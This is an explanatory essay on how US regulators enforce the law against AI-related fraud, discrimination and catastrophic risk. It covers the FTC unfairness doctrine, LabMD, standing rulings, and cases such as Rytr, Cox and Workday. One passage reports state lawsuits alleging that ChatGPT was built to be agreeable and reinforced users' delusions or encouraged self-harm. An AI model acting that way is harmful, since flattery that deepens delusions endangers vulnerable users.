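# Harm-based enforcement of AI law, from fraud and discrimination to catastrophe

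## What is harm-based enforcement, and what must a regulator prove?

In harm-based enforcement, an actual or likely injury prompts an investigation, and the regulator must prove its case before it can impose a penalty or an order. Most of what US authorities have done about artificial intelligence (AI) takes this form. In March 2024, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the investment adviser Delphia $225,000 for claiming to use AI in ways it did not. No authority had examined the AI before Delphia advertised it, and the regulator acted afterwards, using a record of what the company had said and done.

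Licensing works the opposite way. It forbids an activity until an authority approves it on evidence the applicant supplies. In the United States, for example, the owner of a nuclear reactor may not operate it until the owner has supplied evidence of its safety and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has issued a licence. Lawyers call controls that apply before a harm *ex ante* and controls that apply after it *ex post*.

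The choice of method matters for AI because the feared harms differ so much. Fraud happens every day and leaves evidence such as victims' bank statements. Catastrophic risk, at the other extreme, is the chance of very large, possibly irreversible harm from an AI system. Many feared catastrophes are speculative harms, meaning that they have no recorded instance and people must infer their probability from tests, models or analogies. "Speculative" here implies nothing about how likely a harm is, but courts often use the word more dismissively, which causes problems discussed below.

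### Between the licence and the fine

Several other tools lie between these two, and they are easiest to tell apart by who carries the burden of proof. In *AI Safety and Accountability*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese (2023) presents a choice between making developers show that a tool is safe before it is used and making the government show that it is unsafe before removing it from the market. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) distinguish penalties, which a company pays to the government for breaking a rule, from tort damages, which injured people win by suing.

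| Tool | When it operates | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Before the activity begins | The applicant shows that the activity is safe enough |
| Safety standard | During the activity, whether or not anyone gets hurt | The regulator shows that the company broke the rule |
| Incident reporting | Soon after an accident or, in some schemes, a near miss | The company discloses the event; nobody has to prove a violation |
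| Injunction (a court order to stop, or not to start) | While a violation continues, or just before it | The enforcer shows a court that the conduct is unlawful and under way or imminent |
| Recall | After the product reaches the market | The government shows that the product is unsafe |
| Penalty or cease-and-desist order | After a violation | The enforcer proves the violation, including injury where the statute makes injury an element |
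| Damages in tort | After an injury | The injured person shows injury, causation and usually fault |

Regulators can use some of these tools after a breach but before anyone is hurt. For example, a regulator can fine a factory for a missing guard rail even if nobody has fallen. This works only if a rule already requires the guard rail, and the rules for the most capable AI models are few and new.

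In the United States the work of enforcement falls mainly to these authorities:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices across most of the economy, with exceptions for banks, airlines and some others.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal laws against discrimination at work.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the securities markets, including what companies and advisers tell investors.
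- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees lending and other financial services sold to consumers.
- State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, enforce state consumer-protection law and often act where federal agencies do not.

### What an enforcer has to establish

An enforcer starts with an injury that its statute recognises, and statutes differ in what they count as injury more than the phrase "harm-based" suggests. The SEC can punish a misleading statement even if no investor lost money on it. The FTC can likewise punish an advertisement without proving that anyone lost money, if the advertisement is likely to mislead people about something that matters to their choice. Legislators have in effect decided that such deception is harmful enough as a class that the agency doesn't have to find a victim each time. Otherwise, the agency has to show that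 an injury occurred or is likely.

The regulator must also prove causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system, and other companies may have adapted the model or carried the traffic between the developer and the theft. Their article concerns private lawsuits, but a public enforcer faces the same gap in the evidence. Public enforcers are better able to close that gap, since the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents before filing a case.

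A regulator must put its evidence into a record. For the FTC, the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, which contains the agency's founding act, sets out the steps. The commissioners need "reason to believe" that a company has broken or is breaking the law before they issue a complaint. The company gets at least thirty days' notice of a hearing, usually before an administrative law judge, an official who tries cases inside the agency, and the testimony is put in writing. If the commissioners conclude that the practice is unlawful, they publish findings of fact and order the company to cease and desist. The company then has sixty days to ask a federal court of appeals to review the order. The court must accept the agency's findings of fact if evidence supports them, but it doesn't have to accept the agency's reading of the law. An agency is therefore in a much stronger position in court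 with a solid record of injury than with a thin record and a novel theory.

Last, the agency needs a remedy that the law allows. A cease-and-desist order carries no fine, but the company faces fines if it disobeys once the order is final. The statute's text sets a maximum of $10,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments had raised to $41,484 by 2018, and each day of continued disobedience counts separately. A first offender can face a penalty straight away if it knowingly broke an existing FTC rule or knowingly engaged in a practice that the agency had already condemned in a contested case against someone else. Both routes depend on the agency having seen the problem before, which is unlikely when a new kind of AI system causes a new kind of harm.

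### The unfairness test

Fraud and broken promises fall under the ban on deception. For almost everything else a company might do with AI, the FTC has to rely on the ban on "unfair" practices, which Congress deliberately tied to injury. *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), a decision by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the south-east, recounts the history. In 1964 the agency announced that it would weigh consumer injury, public policy, and whether conduct was immoral or unscrupulous. In 1978 it tried to use that authority to ban all advertising directed at children. Congress responded by refusing to fund the FTC, which closed for several days. The commissioners retreated in 1980 to a test centred on injury, and in 1994 Congress wrote that test into the statute as section 45(n) of Title 15.

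Under section 45(n) the FTC may not call a practice unfair unless it establishes each of the following:

1. The practice "causes or is likely to cause" an injury to consumers. The agency needs either a harm that has happened or a sufficient probability of one.
2. The injury is substantial. The 1980 policy statement gave monetary loss as the usual case and added "unwarranted health and safety risks". Emotional distress ordinarily did not qualify, and the agency disclaimed any interest in "merely speculative harms".
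3. Consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury themselves. This should be easy to show for a bystander who never touched the product.
4. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury. A company that sells a general-purpose AI model would have a long list of benefits to offer.

The agency may cite established public policy as evidence but may not make it the primary basis for its decision. The Eleventh Circuit went further and held that a practice must cause substantial injury and also offend a standard already found in a statute, the common law or the Constitution.

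The words "or is likely to cause" allow the FTC to act against a practice that has injured nobody, provided it can show that injury is likely. Harm-based enforcement is therefore not purely reactive, although it is commonly described that way. The agency must also show actual or likely injury when it writes general rules, so it cannot avoid that requirement by regulating a whole industry at once. Its power to act before anyone is injured depends on how probable an injury must be to count as "likely".

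### LabMD and the meaning of "likely"

LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory that held data on more than 750,000 patients. In 2005 LimeWire, a program for sharing music files, was installed on the billing manager's work computer. The folder it shared eventually included a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 9,300 patients. Tiversa, a company that searched such networks for leaked files to sell security services to their owners, downloaded the file in February 2008. After LabMD declined to buy its services, Tiversa reported the leaked file to the FTC and falsely claimed that copies were spreading.

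The FTC filed its complaint in 2013, when there was still no evidence that any patient had suffered identity theft. The administrative law judge dismissed the case after a hearing that ended in July 2015. He found no proof that anyone but Tiversa had downloaded the file, and he ruled that a hypothetical risk of future harm did not show that harm was likely. The commissioners unanimously reversed him in July 2016. They concluded that disclosing medical information without authority was itself a substantial injury, and that further injury was likely because the file had been available for eleven months on a network open to millions of users.

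In its opinion, the FTC interpreted "likely to cause" as meaning a significant risk, and explained that a practice may be unfair if the potential injury is large, even if its probability is low. This interpretation is the most important part of the litigation for catastrophic risk. Suppose a practice has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, for an expected toll of a thousand deaths. Under the FTC's interpretation, the practice could be unfair because the size of the potential harm makes up for its low probability. If "likely" means something closer to "probable", the practice would not meet the standard for unfairness.

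In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), an order suspending the FTC's decision during the appeal, the Eleventh Circuit leaned towards reading "likely" as "probable". The judges wrote that they "do not read the word 'likely' to include something that has a low likelihood", and they doubted that a purely conceptual privacy harm could count as substantial. The FTC had given a fair reply to the complaint that nobody was hurt in its *Order Denying Respondent LabMD, Inc.'s Application for Stay of Final Order*, issued two months earlier. It pointed out that LabMD never told the patients about the leak, so nobody could know how many had suffered. The court was not persuaded, and thought it improbable that a thief would have held the data for years without using it.

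This ruling was preliminary, and the final judgment in 2018 left the question open because the judges assumed that LabMD's conduct was unfair and decided the case on other grounds. But the FTC's position has probably weakened since. In 2016 the court doubted the FTC's reading of the statute even though courts then had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it was in charge of. The Supreme Court abolished that deference in 2024.

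The 1980 statement counts "unwarranted health and safety risks" as a form of substantial injury. The FTC could therefore argue that a company that exposes the public to such a risk has already caused the injury, which would make the dispute over "likely" irrelevant. The LabMD judges quoted the phrase but did not need to test it, because their case was about leaked files. It is unclear how far the argument would succeed against a danger that has never materialised.

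### Orders must be specific

In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit vacated an FTC order against LabMD because its wording was too vague to enforce. The order required LabMD to set up and maintain a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The court imagined the FTC complaining to a judge that the programme lacked some measure, x. LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable programme does not need x, the FTC's expert would testify that it does, and nothing in the order would settle which of them was right. The FTC would lose, because it must prove disobedience by clear and convincing evidence. If the judge ordered x anyway, he would be rewriting the order, and the FTC could return the next month to ask for y, until the court was running the company. The Eleventh Circuit observed that a narrow order, requiring LabMD to stop employees from installing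 unauthorised programs, might have survived.

In the 2016 stay order, the FTC argued that reasonableness was a practical standard that left LabMD free to choose inexpensive measures suited to its shrunken business. It also pointed out that it had put identical language into settlements for more than a decade. Unlike LabMD, however, the companies in those settlements had agreed to the language.

The same difficulty could easily recur with AI. "Cease publishing this false claim" is an enforceable order. "Maintain a reasonably designed programme to prevent your model from causing a disaster" closely resembles the order that the court threw out, and would remain so at least until someone could name the measures such a programme must contain. Enforcement was also slow, with ten years passing between Tiversa's download and the final judgment. LabMD had stopped operating in 2014 and had less than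 $5,000 in cash left by the time of the appeal.

### Why private plaintiffs face a stricter bar

A person who sues in federal court over a feared future harm must meet a requirement that the FTC does not, called standing. Article III of the Constitution confines federal courts to real disputes, and the Supreme Court has read it to require that a plaintiff show an injury in fact.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) shows how hard it can be to establish an injury that has not yet happened. The plaintiffs were Americans whose work involved sensitive communications with people abroad, and they challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' messages. A lower court had let them proceed because there was an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that the government would intercept theirs. The Supreme Court rejected that standard, holding that a threatened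 injury had to be "certainly impending" and that the plaintiffs had offered a "speculative chain of possibilities". Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with three colleagues, thought the interception was about as likely as most future events that common sense can predict. Both sides considered the same facts, so the outcome depended on how probable the law should require an injury to be, as it did in LabMD.

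Eight years later, in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to claims for damages. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for a Treasury Department list of terrorists and serious criminals. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 class members to potential creditors, and the Court held that those people could sue. The other 6,332 members had the same error in their files, but TransUnion had not sent their files to a creditor in the period at issue, so the Court found that they had suffered no concrete harm. By five votes to four, it held that a risk of future harm cannot on its own support a claim for damages. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *No Concrete Harm, No Standing* that such a risk can support a request for an injunction if it is "sufficiently imminent and substantial".

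Congress cannot fix this by passing a statute that lets anyone sue over a dangerous AI system. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) quotes the justices as writing that Congress "may not simply enact an injury into existence". They reasoned that if uninjured people could sue over violations of federal law, they would be taking over a job that Article II of the Constitution gives to the executive branch. An agency that sues a lawbreaker is doing that job, so it does not have to show that the lawbreaker injured the agency or any particular citizen.

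So if its statute allows, a government enforcer may act on a risk that would not give a private plaintiff standing in federal court. Section 45(n) sets the limit for the FTC. That limit can be nearly as strict as the standing requirement, and LabMD benefited from it, but it is ordinary legislation, so Congress could lower the threshold for any category of danger. Article III does not bind state courts, and some states have looser rules about who may sue.

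### The limit on money

Until 2021 the FTC had a quick way to recover money for consumers. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it go straight to a federal judge for an injunction, and for decades many courts assumed that a judge who could issue an injunction could also order a company to repay what it had taken. The agency brought dozens of cases a year on this basis. In one, the trial judge ordered Scott Tucker, whose companies made deceptive payday loans, to pay $1.27 billion.

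The U.S. Supreme Court's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) unanimously overturned that award because the section mentions injunctions, which concern future conduct, but not money. Other parts of the act do provide for money, under conditions that would be pointless if the agency could skip them. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) sets out what the agency must now do to recover money for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It must win its administrative case, wait until the order is final, and then file a separate lawsuit within three years of the violation. In that lawsuit, it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A bill introduced that spring would have restored the old power, but it never became law.

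The FTC kept its penalties for companies that violate orders, settlements or rules, its special powers under statutes such as the one on children's online privacy, and its power to seek injunctions. The Congressional Research Service notes that section 13(b) still covers a company that "is about to violate" the law. The decision thus hurt the FTC most in the work it does best, recovering money for people who have already been cheated, and left its one forward-looking power intact. That power is limited, however, because to show that a company is about to commit an unfair practice, the FTC must still show that the practice is likely to cause substantial injury.

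### Two explanations for inaction

When an authority does nothing about a catastrophic AI risk, there are two quite different reasons why that might be.

One is a mandate gap, because no statute makes any agency responsible for catastrophic AI risk. The EEOC could have complete evidence that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen and still have no power to act, because its statutes concern discrimination at work.

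The other is a structural mismatch, in which a regulator's trigger, standard of proof and remedies fit a risk poorly, regardless of which subjects its mandate covers. The FTC's mandate, for example, covers nearly every company that sells an AI model, and a pathogen released with a model's help would certainly injure consumers. But to act before such a release, the agency would have to prove that the injury was likely, link it to the developer's choices, and draft an order precise enough for a judge to enforce.

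The explanations call for different repairs. If the problem is a gap in mandates, Congress could close it by adding catastrophic risk to some agency's list of subjects. If the problem is structural, that agency would still have to wait for an injury it could prove. The explanations also predict different first movers. If mandates matter more, early action should come from bodies whose statutes name the danger. If structure matters more, it should come from bodies that can withhold permission or impose restrictions without proving harm, including some that no legislature has asked to consider AI catastrophe.

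## Why does after-the-fact enforcement suit AI fraud?

The FTC and the SEC have clear authority over false commercial claims, and the main evidence is usually the company's own advertisement, so fraud cases face neither a mandate gap nor a structural mismatch. To prove deception, the FTC must show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it matters to their decision (Ferguson, 2024, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The agency compares what the company said with what the product did, so it doesn't have to predict what an AI system might do.

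Workado is a clear example. It advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing on general-purpose content had found the tool to be 53 percent accurate, not much better than a coin toss. The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may no longer advertise the tool's accuracy unless it has what the FTC calls competent and reliable evidence.

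### The record since 2024

Most of the other cases follow the same pattern. In September 2024 the FTC grouped five of them as Operation AI Comply. Four appear below, and the fifth, against Rytr, was much harder. Werner (2024) later updated *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* with the 2025 outcomes of the three online-shop cases.

| Company | Enforcer and date of action | What the company claimed | What the enforcer alleged | Result |
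|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | SEC, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | SEC, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| FBA Machine | FTC, June 2024 | "AI-powered" online shops would bring guaranteed income | Customers lost more than $15.9 million | Permanent shutdown |
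| DoNotPay | FTC, September 2024 | It offered a "robot lawyer" | It never tested the service against a human lawyer's work | $193,000 and notices to subscribers |
| Ascend Ecom | FTC, September 2024 | Shops would earn five figures a month by the second year | Customers lost at least $25 million | Permanent ban from the trade |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | FTC, September 2024 | Clients could make $10,000 a month | It had no evidence for the figure | Permanent ban from the trade |
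| Nate (its founder) | SEC, April 2025 | AI completed shoppers' purchases | Workers, mostly overseas, did so by hand while investors put in over $42 million | Civil suit, alongside criminal charges |
| Air AI | FTC, settled March 2026 | Buyers of its business products would profit or get refunds | The earnings and refund claims were false | $18 million judgment, $50,000 of it payable |

The losses in these cases are financial, so an agency can add them up and a court can order repayment. The victims also know they have been harmed. According to the FTC, Ascend received numerous complaints, pressed customers to delete bad reviews, and threatened to withhold a promised buyback from those who had posted them. LabMD's patients, by contrast, did not know that their files had leaked.

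After-the-fact enforcement also suits AI fraud because the same schemes recur. Ascend, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine all promised some version of an online shop that a customer could buy for tens of thousands of dollars and let AI run at a profit. Sellers made similar promises long before AI, and the FTC's Business Opportunity Rule requires them to document their earnings claims. Air AI allegedly violated that rule and another on telemarketing. The FTC's remedies for rule violations survived the Supreme Court's AMG decision, so the agency has stronger tools against a familiar fraud than against a new one.

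Enforcers can also interrupt a fraud that is still running. In all three online-shop cases, the FTC persuaded a federal court to halt the business during the litigation and put it under a receiver, an outsider who takes control of the company's assets. Some customers had already lost their savings by then, but the halt could still protect people who might have signed up later.

### One case from claim to final order

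In 2023 Cox Media Group, a media and marketing company based in Georgia, offered advertisers a service called Active Listening. It told them AI could identify likely buyers from conversations near people's phones and other smart devices. The company wrote on its website, "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely" (FTC, quoted in Godoy 2026).

The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to anyone, and that Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The firms also told customers that people had opted in to being overheard, when those people had only accepted the terms of service of various apps. The customers were small businesses that paid for targeting they never got. The FTC added that if the service had worked as advertised, collecting household conversations without proper consent would itself have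 broken the law.

On 21 May 2026 the FTC's commissioners voted 2-0 to issue three complaints and accept three settlements. The public had thirty days to comment, and the FTC made the orders final on 27 August (MLex, *US FTC finalizes orders with Cox, two other firms*, 2026). Cox owed $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*, and their lawyers already held the money in escrow, ready to transfer within eight days.

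Godoy calls the payment a fine, but the FTC says the money will go to Cox's customers as redress. Because the companies settled, the agency did not have to sue separately for the money. Each later violation of the orders can bring a fine of up to $53,088.

The orders forbid the companies from misrepresenting the features of their marketing services, their ability to target a location, their use of voice data, and people's consent to that use. A judge can tell whether a company has disobeyed such an order, but could not do so with the order in LabMD, which required a "reasonably designed" security programme. The case was also quick by comparison, with the final order coming about three months after the complaint and roughly three years after the false claims.

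### Rytr and the tool that might deceive

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 functions, one of which drafted customer reviews. The FTC's *Complaint* against the company (2024) describes a user who typed in little more than "this product" and "dog shampoo" and received an enthusiastic review about a dog that smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Subscribers on the $29-a-month plan could generate unlimited reviews. Twenty-four subscribers produced more than 10,000 each, and one produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

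Rytr hadn't lied to anyone about its product, so the FTC relied on two other theories. One was that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. This doctrine goes back to a 1922 case in which the Supreme Court held a manufacturer responsible for selling falsely labelled clothing to shopkeepers, who knew the labels were false, although shoppers did not. The other theory was unfairness, which requires actual or likely substantial injury. The commissioners split 3-2, and in December 2024 the FTC finalized an order that banned Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews. The terms in the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) include no payment.

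The two dissenters, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, pointed out that the FTC had not identified one Rytr review that anyone had posted. "Unfairness requires proof—not speculation—of harm," Holyoak wrote. She argued that if injury were likely, the agency should have been able to find an example. She also thought an honest customer might benefit from a first draft, even one with errors to correct. Ferguson objected that the majority's theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers. He accepted that the FTC may punish the supplier of a tool with no reasonable lawful use. If a tool also has lawful uses, he would hold the supplier liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the particular customer would use it to break the law.

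The order's defenders disputed the comparison with pencils. Smith (2024), in *The Growing AI Conundrum*, written for the watchdog Truth in Advertising, argued that people bought the review tool because it fabricated convincing experiences. She noted that consumers have no financial reason to pay for help with honest reviews, and that Rytr marketed to companies. Consumer Reports (2024) said in a comment to the FTC that fake reviews persist because of a lack of consequences, including for platforms that facilitate them.

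In December 2025 the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, voted 2-0 to set the order aside. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* adopted the dissenters' reasoning that the complaint had not shown that injury was likely or that Rytr knew of any unlawful use. It also cited the White House's AI Action Plan, which had directed the agency to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) called the decision "a green light for scammers". Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) advised companies to expect the agency to demand evidence of consumer harm before alleging unfairness.

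The dissenters were right about the complaint, but the facts behind it look worse for Rytr than they acknowledged. An honest customer is unlikely to need 83,000 reviews of removal firms, and Rytr had records of this use, which might well have given it "reason to know". The FTC could also have searched review sites for text that matched Rytr's output, starting with the subscriber who signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name. No court ruled on the case, so the law on such tools remains unsettled.

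Holyoak's inference from the lack of an example was reasonable for a service that had been on sale for more than three years. If thousands of fake reviews were reaching the public, somebody should have been able to point to one. The same inference would be unreliable for a danger whose first example would be a disaster.

The FTC still pursues some suppliers. In the Cox case it charged MindSift and 1010 Digital Works with providing the means to deceive, because they had given Cox misleading marketing materials to use on its customers. Unlike Rytr, those firms had supplied false statements of their own. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes a shift from policing the tool to policing whoever publishes the fake review. A general-purpose AI model has many lawful uses, so under this approach the FTC has little to act on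 until a user misuses it.

### Claims that a chatbot is safe

State attorneys general are now trying to use deception law against a much more serious kind of harm. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and simulate compassion so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others. They also allege that it helped users plan mass shootings, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI answers that it has built age-specific protections, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system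 can be perfect. Florida had sued the company in June.

The states rely on consumer-protection law and argue, in part, that OpenAI misled the public about safety and failed to disclose known risks. This argument reduces the need to prove that a chatbot caused a particular suicide, which is very difficult. A state that alleges deception can focus on what the company told the public and what it knew at the time, although it will probably still need evidence of causation to win damages for the injuries.

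"Safe" is a much vaguer claim than "98 percent accurate", however, and courts often excuse vague praise as sales talk. The states would have a stronger case if they found a specific promise that OpenAI broke, or an internal test whose results contradicted its public statements. The FTC asked for this kind of information in 2025, when it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children. That inquiry was a study without a specific law-enforcement purpose, but it shows how an agency can start gathering the facts it needs to check a safety claim.

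Some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless someone shows that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua. Like a licence, this would put the burden of proof on the developer before the activity begins. It is a surprising request in a consumer-protection suit, and probably the hardest part to win. A court would have to connect the restriction to the alleged deception and then decide how a developer could prove alignment, when there is no accepted test for it.

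### Do the penalties deter?

Suppose a company gains *G* from a false claim and has a probability *p* of getting caught. If the only consequence is having to give back *G*, the company still expects to keep (1 − *p*)*G*. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught, it keeps three quarters of the gain on average. Redress alone therefore cannot deter a company that cares only about money, unless detection is certain. Legal costs, bad publicity and twenty years of oversight make false claims less attractive, but nobody has put reliable figures on them for these cases.

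The publicly known penalties look small beside the businesses involved. Rytr earned $3.8 million from all its functions between June 2022 and May 2023, and it lost one of those functions in its settlement. Air AI's operators must pay $50,000 of an $18 million judgment, less than 0.3 percent, because they could not afford more. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* notes that this relief depends on their sworn financial disclosures. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it causes, so the threat of liability deters it too little. Large companies can absorb much bigger penalties. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* credits the consumer-protection strategy behind the new suits with winning $942 million from Meta, which is about two days of Meta's 2024 revenue. The FTC's announcements about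 Cox and DoNotPay do not give revenue from the deceptive services, so it is impossible to say whether either company earned more from its service than it paid.

Companies' behaviour offers further evidence on deterrence, but it is mixed. When customers of an online-shop scheme called Passive Scaling demanded refunds and sued, its operator renamed it FBA Machine and carried on, according to the FTC. Private lawsuits did not deter him, and it took a court-appointed receiver to stop him. Rytr, by contrast, had withdrawn its review function by the time the FTC announced the case. Enforcement stops the companies it reaches, but how many others it discourages is unknown, because a company that decides against making a false claim leaves no record of that decision.

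Weak deterrence is tolerable in fraud because the FTC gets another chance to act. When a scheme isn't deterred, its customers lose money, but a court may recover some of it, and their complaints help the FTC bring the next case.

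## Does it suit AI discrimination equally well?

The law against discrimination is about as well developed as the law against fraud, so the main difficulty is finding out that an injury has happened. When a biased algorithm turns someone down for a job, a flat or a loan, that person, unlike a fraud victim, usually sees only a refusal.

### Why the law fits

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work based on race, sex, religion and national origin. A 1967 law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination, and similar laws cover housing (1968) and credit (1974). None of these statutes mentions AI, but they apply whatever tool the employer, landlord or lender used to make a decision. They also specify the protected groups and who enforces the law, so there is no mandate gap.

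An enforcer doesn't have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, a company that required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better-paid jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones and hadn't been shown to relate to job performance. Lawyers call discrimination shown by unequal outcomes between groups "disparate impact". This standard suits AI well because a model can learn a bias that nobody intended.

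The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists what a plaintiff must establish in an age case:

1. A significant disparity that disadvantages a protected group.
2. The specific practice or selection criterion at issue.
3. A causal link between the practice and the disparity.

Under Title VII, the employer can then defend itself by showing that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. It can still lose if it refused an equally good alternative that would have excluded fewer people. Both sides argue mainly from statistics about outcomes, so the plaintiff doesn't need to explain how the model works inside.

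The losses are also easy to express in money. A court can award a rejected applicant the wages they would have earned, although Title VII allows no punitive damages for unintentional discrimination.

### Three cases that ended in payment

iTutorGroup hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. Its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, the EEOC alleged. HR Dive describes how this came to light. An applicant entered her real date of birth and got an immediate rejection. About a day later she applied again with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical information, and the company offered her an interview. The EEOC (2023) announced that iTutorGroup would pay $365,000 over its rejection of more than 200 applicants, which works out at no more than about $1,800 each. The company denied the allegations.

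Duane Morris' *EEOC Settles Its First Discrimination Lawsuit Involving Artificial Intelligence Hiring Software* (2023) treats this as the agency's first AI case, but a fixed age limit barely counts as artificial intelligence. The limit was also unusually easy to detect. If a model had learned to prefer younger applicants from dozens of details in their work histories, changing one line of the form might not have changed the result.

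In the second case, Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have covered most of her rent. The landlord refused her because SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, had given her too low a score. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, the plaintiffs argued that the score counted debts unrelated to rent but ignored the voucher, which disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and a federal judge approved the settlement in November 2024. The company also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation had validated the score. For those applicants, the settlement works much like a licensing requirement, but it came only after a lawsuit.

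In the third case, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general. One of its models had used the average loan default rate among former students of an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. The settlement requires Earnest to test them and report to the attorney general's office. A rejected applicant could hardly have traced the refusal to their college's default rate. Finding the connection took an investigation by the attorney general's office, which can demand a company's documents before going to court.

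All three cases depended on unusually good access to evidence. The tutor could reapply with one detail changed, Louis learned that a score had led to her rejection, and the attorney general could examine the lender's internal workings. Most rejected applicants have none of these advantages.

### What one applicant cannot see

The usual first check for disparate impact is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978. An investigator divides the less successful group's selection rate by the more successful group's. If the result, called the impact ratio, is below 0.8, the practice deserves a closer look.

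Suppose a hiring tool screens 80 men and 40 women and passes 48 of the men and 12 of the women on to an interview:

- The selection rate for men is 48 ÷ 80 = 0.6.
- The selection rate for women is 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3.
- The impact ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, well below 0.8.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If sex made no difference to the outcome, a gap this wide would appear only a few times in a thousand.

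None of the 28 rejected women could see this. The tool also rejected 32 men, so even a complete list of rejected applicants would contain more men than women. To detect the bias, a woman would have to know how many men and women applied and how many of each succeeded.

Even with those figures, she would struggle to prove her own case. If the women were as well qualified as the men and had passed at the same rate, 24 of them would have got interviews instead of 12. So 12 of the 28 rejected women missed out on an interview because of the tool's bias, but nobody can tell which 12. For any one of them, the chance that bias made the difference is 12 ÷ 28, or about 43 percent, and civil courts usually require more than 50 percent. Group proof avoids this problem, because a court can calculate the loss to the whole group and divide the compensation.

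Discrimination is also harder to detect at small employers. If a company interviewed 6 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio would again be 0.5, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time. An investigator would have to combine records from many employers that used the same tool, and those records belong to the employers or the vendor.

### Mobley v. Workday

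A lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organisations, shows how hard it can be to obtain such records. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job advertisement and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him, sometimes within hours.

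Mobley's experience is suspicious, but it can't prove bias. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that average chance, someone who applied 100 times would have roughly a 1 in 2,600 chance of getting no offer. But if a million people each applied 100 times, nearly 400 of them would get no offers by chance alone. Real applicants also differ in their qualifications and in how well the jobs suit them, which makes long runs of rejection more common.

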